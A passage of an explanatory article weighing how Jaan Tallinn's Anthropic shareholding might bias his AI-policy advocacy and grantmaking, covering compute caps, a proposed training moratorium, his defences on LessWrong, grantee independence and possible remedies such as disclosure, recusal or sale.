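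The effect on Anthropic would depend on where a government set the limit on training compute. According to Dina, an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cap at that level would leave most of Anthropic's recent training legal, and would help the company if competitors relied on larger runs. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed a draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that level. Frontier labs passed 10^24 years ago, so the treaty would stop them from training new frontier models.

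The effect of a limit also depends on what it measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it particular skills. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that loss doesn't reflect the gains from that later training, and that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. He also argued that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and which might be riskier.

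Kaplan took his example from OpenAI's figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, so a regulator looking only at loss would rank GPT-4.5 as more advanced, although o3 was better at mathematics and coding. His objection may well be right, but every lab has a commercial reason to prefer a measure on which its rivals reach the limit first.

### Tallinn's own list of priorities

Tallinn publishes his policy priorities on his website. In spring 2024 he went through the six then on the list on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu:

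1. **Data-centre certification.** Developers could train frontier models only in data centres that met certain guarantees, ideally built into the hardware. Large labs with established cloud suppliers would find this easier than newcomers, so it might help Anthropic.
2. **Speed limits.** Developers would have to limit how fast their models ran, since AI could otherwise think perhaps a million times faster than people. This would make a commercial model less useful and would probably cost Anthropic sales.
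3. **Liability.** The law would pass responsibility for an accident back to whoever could most easily fix the problem. That would often be the developer.
4. **Labelling.** People should be able to tell AI output from human work. Tallinn called this the easiest of the six, and it would hardly affect Anthropic's value.
5. **Veto committees.** He described these only as a more complicated idea about governance. A committee that could block Anthropic's projects would add to the risk of owning its shares.
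6. **Global off-switches.** One version would have chips turn themselves off unless they kept receiving signed digital permissions. Investors would have to allow for the chance that somebody used the switch.

Certification is the only one of the six ideas that has a clear way of helping Anthropic. A shareholder trying to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to propose speed limits and off-switches. However, Tallinn described most of these ideas only briefly, and officials drafting the rules could add exemptions or technical standards that suited the largest labs.

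### The training moratorium

Tallinn went further in his BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg in December 2026, saying he expected extinction within a few years if people did not keep AI under human control. He argued that AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop". Existing models could remain in use while people prepared to take the next steps more carefully, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). He cited the administration's decision to block an Anthropic model as a move in the right direction, though that decision is unlikely to have helped his own investment.

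A moratorium is the hardest policy to classify because it would affect Anthropic's value in opposite ways. Critics make a serious argument that Anthropic could keep selling Claude while competitors could not train anything better, and that it would save the enormous cost of developing new models. A company that had been spending heavily to stay ahead could become very profitable if the law guaranteed its position. According to Dina, the BBC also mentioned sceptics who think leading labs ask for regulation to keep competitors from catching up.

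However, Anthropic's share price depends on growth. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the company's value comes from expected profits on existing models and 70% from models it has yet to build. A permanent halt would wipe out the 70%. The existing business would have to become more than three times as valuable to make up the loss (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3). If it only doubled in value, Anthropic would be worth 60% of what it was before.

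A short moratorium would do much less damage, since it would only postpone those future profits. The accounts of the interview do not include how long the halt would last or how governments would enforce it. If the United States stopped and China did not, Chinese labs could catch up with Anthropic. Even a worldwide halt might allow weaker companies to train models as good as the best existing ones. Anthropic's lead would then shrink, and price competition would reduce its profits.

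A lasting worldwide halt would therefore probably lower Anthropic's value, though a short one that kept every lab at its current position could conceivably raise it. Tallinn's call for a halt might also raise the value of the shares even if no government adopts it. Some critics say frightening predictions advertise AI products by implying that they are very capable. No one has shown that his warnings have affected the share price.

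### How Amodei's proposals differ

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, opposes a general pause and asks for much less than a moratorium: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had again called this regulatory capture.

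Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could keep developing and selling new models, though it and other frontier labs would face delays. The plan would probably have a small effect on the company's value, which would be positive if smaller competitors struggled with the requirements. A shareholder who only wanted a higher share price would be much safer supporting this plan than supporting Tallinn's cause.

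Anthropic's position once looked closer to Tallinn's. In June, TheJournal.ie ran an Agence France-Presse story headlined *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026). But by November Anthropic's chief executive was arguing against a general pause, and a month later Tallinn was calling for training to stop.

### How much money is at stake

At the first-day closing price, Tallinn's stake was worth about $18.3 billion. A 1% change in Anthropic's value would change its value by about $183 million, which is more than the approximately $140 million he has reportedly given away in total.

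The calculation shows how much Tallinn would gain or lose from a given change in Anthropic's value, but not whether the rules would raise or lower it. He would gain $183 million if SB 53 raised that value by 1%, but lose $7.3 billion if a moratorium cut it by 40%, as in the example above.

So the stake gives Tallinn a reason to favour mild rules that hamper competitors and to avoid a long halt. He has taken the opposite position in his recent grants and his BBC interview. His financial interest could still affect smaller, less noticed choices, such as which companies a law exempts or where it sets a computing limit, where a shareholder and a safety advocate might easily want different things.

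## Tallinn's defence, the independence of the groups he funds, and the possible remedies

Tallinn's main defence is that someone would have funded Anthropic anyway, and that an investor worried about safety was better than one who wasn't. This explains why he bought the shares, but it doesn't settle whether owning them could affect his judgement now, or the judgement of groups that depend on his grants.

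### The displacement argument

In a 2023 interview with Semafor, Tallinn said he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". A start-up raises a limited amount in each funding round, so investors who worry about AI safety leave less room for those who don't. They may also get the company to listen to their concerns. By then, Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He was also an early backer and board member of the AI lab DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

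The argument assumes that other investors were available. Forbes.kz supports that assumption, reporting that Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others in early 2021, although Semafor reports that Tallinn reached out first. Tallinn has since written on LessWrong that Anthropic could have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation, and that venture capitalists funded several other companies started by people from OpenAI. But the largest of those deals came after the release of ChatGPT, when investors were much keener on AI than in 2021.

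It also assumes that the other investors would have made Anthropic worse. Tallinn's impression is that the founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to influence their early strategy much. His money may have spared them that pressure for a year or two, but hardly longer. By the time of the Semafor interview, Google had invested $300 million, five times what Forbes estimates Tallinn has invested in total. The 2026 public offering raised more than $80 billion.

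The two parts of the defence are in tension. If Anthropic could easily have replaced Tallinn as an investor, his money did little to speed up AI, but it also gave the company little reason to listen to him. Being harder to replace would have given him more influence, but also more responsibility for creating another competitor. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings at the time because a new lab was also "proliferation".

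Tallinn's influence on Anthropic seems to have been modest. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had once run MIRI, rather than taking one himself. Muehlhauser joined the board and stepped down in 2024. Tallinn also credited Anthropic with delaying its first chatbot over safety concerns, but he did not attribute the delay to his investment. Anthropic did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking labs for a six-month pause. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company never signs petitions.

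"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained about people being concerned in private while publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem. If owning part of a lab gave him little say over it, the main remaining reason to keep the shares is that they could fund his donations.

### What the dates rule out

Tallinn was worried about AI long before he could profit from Anthropic. Semafor traces his concern to a four-hour meeting in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In November 2020, shortly before Anthropic's founding, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat.

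These dates rule out the idea that Tallinn invented his fears to promote his Anthropic shares. He is also unlikely to have adopted them to promote any other AI company, since he spoke with Yudkowsky a year before DeepMind existed.

Tallinn's support for AI safety before he invested in Anthropic does not rule out the stake's influence on his later funding. A doctor might prescribe a drug for ten years before buying shares in its maker. Her early prescriptions would show that she believed in the drug, but not that she would readily switch if a better one appeared. Most of the advocacy groups Tallinn now funds were founded after he acquired his stake, so he already had something to gain or lose when he chose to support them.

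The record supports Tallinn more strongly on limits to computing power. He was discussing them in 2019, and in 2023 he told Semafor that capping the computing power used for training was the best thing governments could do to limit AI. He held much the same view before and after he bought the shares, so it cannot have come from the stake.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Tallinn gave a fuller defence on LessWrong, in reply to a post that portrayed Anthropic's leading researchers as "moderate accelerationists" and criticised the safety movement for backing them. He acknowledged that people often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him, and called this a fair criticism under functional decision theory, in which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor's refusal might change nothing, because somebody else would invest instead, but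 if every safety-minded investor and engineer had refused, Anthropic might have struggled to get started.

Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He said that AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly. Fast progress would probably also raise the value of AI shares, so his stake would gain value when the money is most needed.

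Much of this depends on whether Tallinn can sell his shares. When another user asked whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic, he did not answer directly, but said that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving and that the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's public listing should make his stake easier to sell once any lock-up ends.

The insurance argument also doesn't require him to keep the whole stake. At the first-day closing price, 1% of it would pay for more than five grant rounds the size of SFF's 2025 round. He would need the rest only if he meant to give on a far larger scale.

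Tallinn said he was open to improving the policy. He mentioned Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai said he had not wanted to signal approval of the company's plans or become involved in work he thought made catastrophe more likely. He also worried that a stake would bias him in the company's favour.

Dai based his refusal on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics rather than functional decision theory. He suspects that one person's choice is seldom linked closely enough to other people's for functional decision theory to matter much. A reader can therefore reject that theory and still think Tallinn should have declined.

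Tallinn replied that the danger of signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares around the time he invested. He still did not think it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. He agreed with another user's suggestion that investing in a lab can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticise the company later.

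### Whether grantees go easy on Anthropic

Tallinn's admission supports a worry within the safety movement that donors' shares in Anthropic make grantees too gentle with the company. This is almost the opposite of David Sacks's charge that AI safety advocates exaggerate the danger. A group might soften its criticism of Anthropic, judge OpenAI more harshly for the same conduct, or propose rules that happen to suit Anthropic. Donors would not have to ask for any of this. They might prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's success, and other groups would notice who was getting the money.

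Good character gives little protection against a conflict of interest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* doubted that anyone would knowingly face a choice between their equity and human survival. People measure AI risk so poorly that the stakes of any one decision are unclear, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the stakes are unclear.

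Tallinn's grants are some evidence against the worry. One member of the effective altruism movement who set out the argument expected that Anthropic's employees would not fund groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, whose work implies that Anthropic should slow down or stop. If Anthropic shares affected Tallinn the same way, he should avoid those groups too, but he has funded both and let two of MIRI's leaders help direct his money as SFF recommenders.

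Other grantees have been openly critical. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, one of the largest recipients in the 2025 round, and thinks many in the movement are too close to AI companies. Lightcone Infrastructure, another grantee, runs LessWrong, where users questioned Tallinn about his investment.

Evidence that these groups are gentle with Anthropic is harder to find, because it would consist partly of criticism that nobody published. SaferAI's ratings put Anthropic first, but this is ambiguous evidence because Anthropic may deserve the position. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, though he doubted whether anyone should be building such systems. The Future of Life Institute's safety index has also put Anthropic first, but it is not much of an independent check because Tallinn co-founded the institute.

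A user in the LessWrong exchange also complained that Tallinn's own policy priorities were too soft. The user argued that data-centre certification, speed limits and off-switches were so complicated that labs could go along with them and find loopholes, and suggested paying for local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list of priorities was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. His call on the BBC for training to stop, which Dina reports, went well beyond that list.

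Tallinn has more than financial ties to some of the groups he funds. He was on the board of the Center for AI Safety as of December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile published for a Singapore conference on AI. A director helps govern an organisation, so the center was less independent of him than a group that only received his grants.

No grantee appears to have publicly accused Tallinn of asking it to go easy on Anthropic. This is weak evidence of independence, because a group hoping for another grant has good reason to keep quiet. Budgets may provide better evidence over time. If Anthropic wealth shapes the field, groups that call for binding limits on frontier labs should grow more slowly than other AI safety groups over the next five years. PauseAI Global's first large grant from Tallinn is evidence against such influence, but it is only one grant.

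### What Moskovitz did with his shares

A spokesman told The New York Times, in the article that Jacobine quotes, that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz also said Anthropic and the other frontier labs should slow down.

The transfer answers the accusation that regulation would enrich him, but it leaves his grantees dependent on Anthropic's share price. According to Bass (2026), the shares went to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and make up most of its portfolio. If they accounted for 60% of its assets, a halving of the share price would reduce what the foundation could give away by 30%. METR is less exposed than Bass suggests, because it has sought other donors, but the concern is reasonable for any group that relies on the foundation.

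Donors who give away shares may also keep a say in how the money is spent. They no longer get richer when the price rises, but the causes they care about receive more money. For someone who has decided to give away most of a fortune, that could be nearly as strong an incentive as personal gain.

### What each remedy would fix

Tallinn could respond to the conflict in several ways. They differ in whether he would still gain from a rise in Anthropic's shares, and in whether the shares would still pay for his grants:

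| Remedy | Would he still gain? | Would grants still depend on the share price? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| Recusal from some grant decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Blind trust | Yes, until the trustee sells | Yes, until the trustee sells |
| Sale, with the proceeds invested outside AI | No | No |
| Gift to a foundation that keeps the shares | Not personally | Yes |
| Gift to a foundation that sells them | No | No |

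Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Tallinn could start immediately. He could publish the size of his stake, any sales and all his grants. Publishing all his grants would be a substantial change, because he said on LessWrong that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's grants page. Grantees could also mention his stake whenever they rate Anthropic or brief a legislator. Disclosure would not change his incentives, but it would let other people decide how much to discount the advice.

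**Recusal** would mean Tallinn giving up his say over certain grants, such as those to groups that rate AI companies or lobby on AI bills. SFF's panel already does much of the choosing, so he would mainly have to stop weighting the recommenders and adjusting the final amounts for those applicants. The grantees would still know the money was his. Moskovitz, who joined the 2026 round as a funder, would not be an ideal substitute, because the nonprofit that received his Anthropic stake may still hold shares.

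In a **blind trust**, a trustee buys and sells investments without telling the owner. This suits someone with a mixed portfolio, who soon loses track of what is in it. Tallinn would know that his trust started with a very large block of Anthropic shares, and would have to assume it still held them until he heard otherwise.

**Selling his stake** would remove both his own interest and his grantees' dependence on his shares, provided he did not put the proceeds into a rival lab. He would lose the insurance he values and whatever influence the stake gives him. If a lock-up prevents him from selling now, he could still commit to a fixed timetable for sales.

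Giving the shares away would have the same effect only if the recipient sold them. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of the company's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and Tallinn may face similar limits.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" members who will eventually choose most of the company's board. Tallinn could not meet that standard while he owned Anthropic shares. As a private donor, he has no duty to meet it, but it would be a sensible rule for anyone who grades Anthropic's safety or chooses the people who do.

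Tallinn could also restrict how grantees use his money. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. Tallinn could similarly bar grantees from spending his money on lobbying. That would weaken the link between his shares and new laws, but it would also take money from the campaigns for stricter rules that he wants to support.

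Even a complete sale by Tallinn would not make the AI safety field independent of Anthropic. Pollard reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the value of this giving depends on the share price. Safety groups that want to be independent of Anthropic will need money from governments or from foundations without a large holding in the company.

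### What Tallinn has said about his own shares

Tallinn does not appear to have made a public pledge like the founders' or a transfer like Moskovitz's. His policy of spending the proceeds on AI safety is a statement of intent with no amount, date or legal commitment.

A pledge would not necessarily settle the matter either. Canelakes notes that the founders' promises are voluntary and revocable. If Tallinn made a similar promise, he would still own the shares until he carried it out, and the money available to his grantees would still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.
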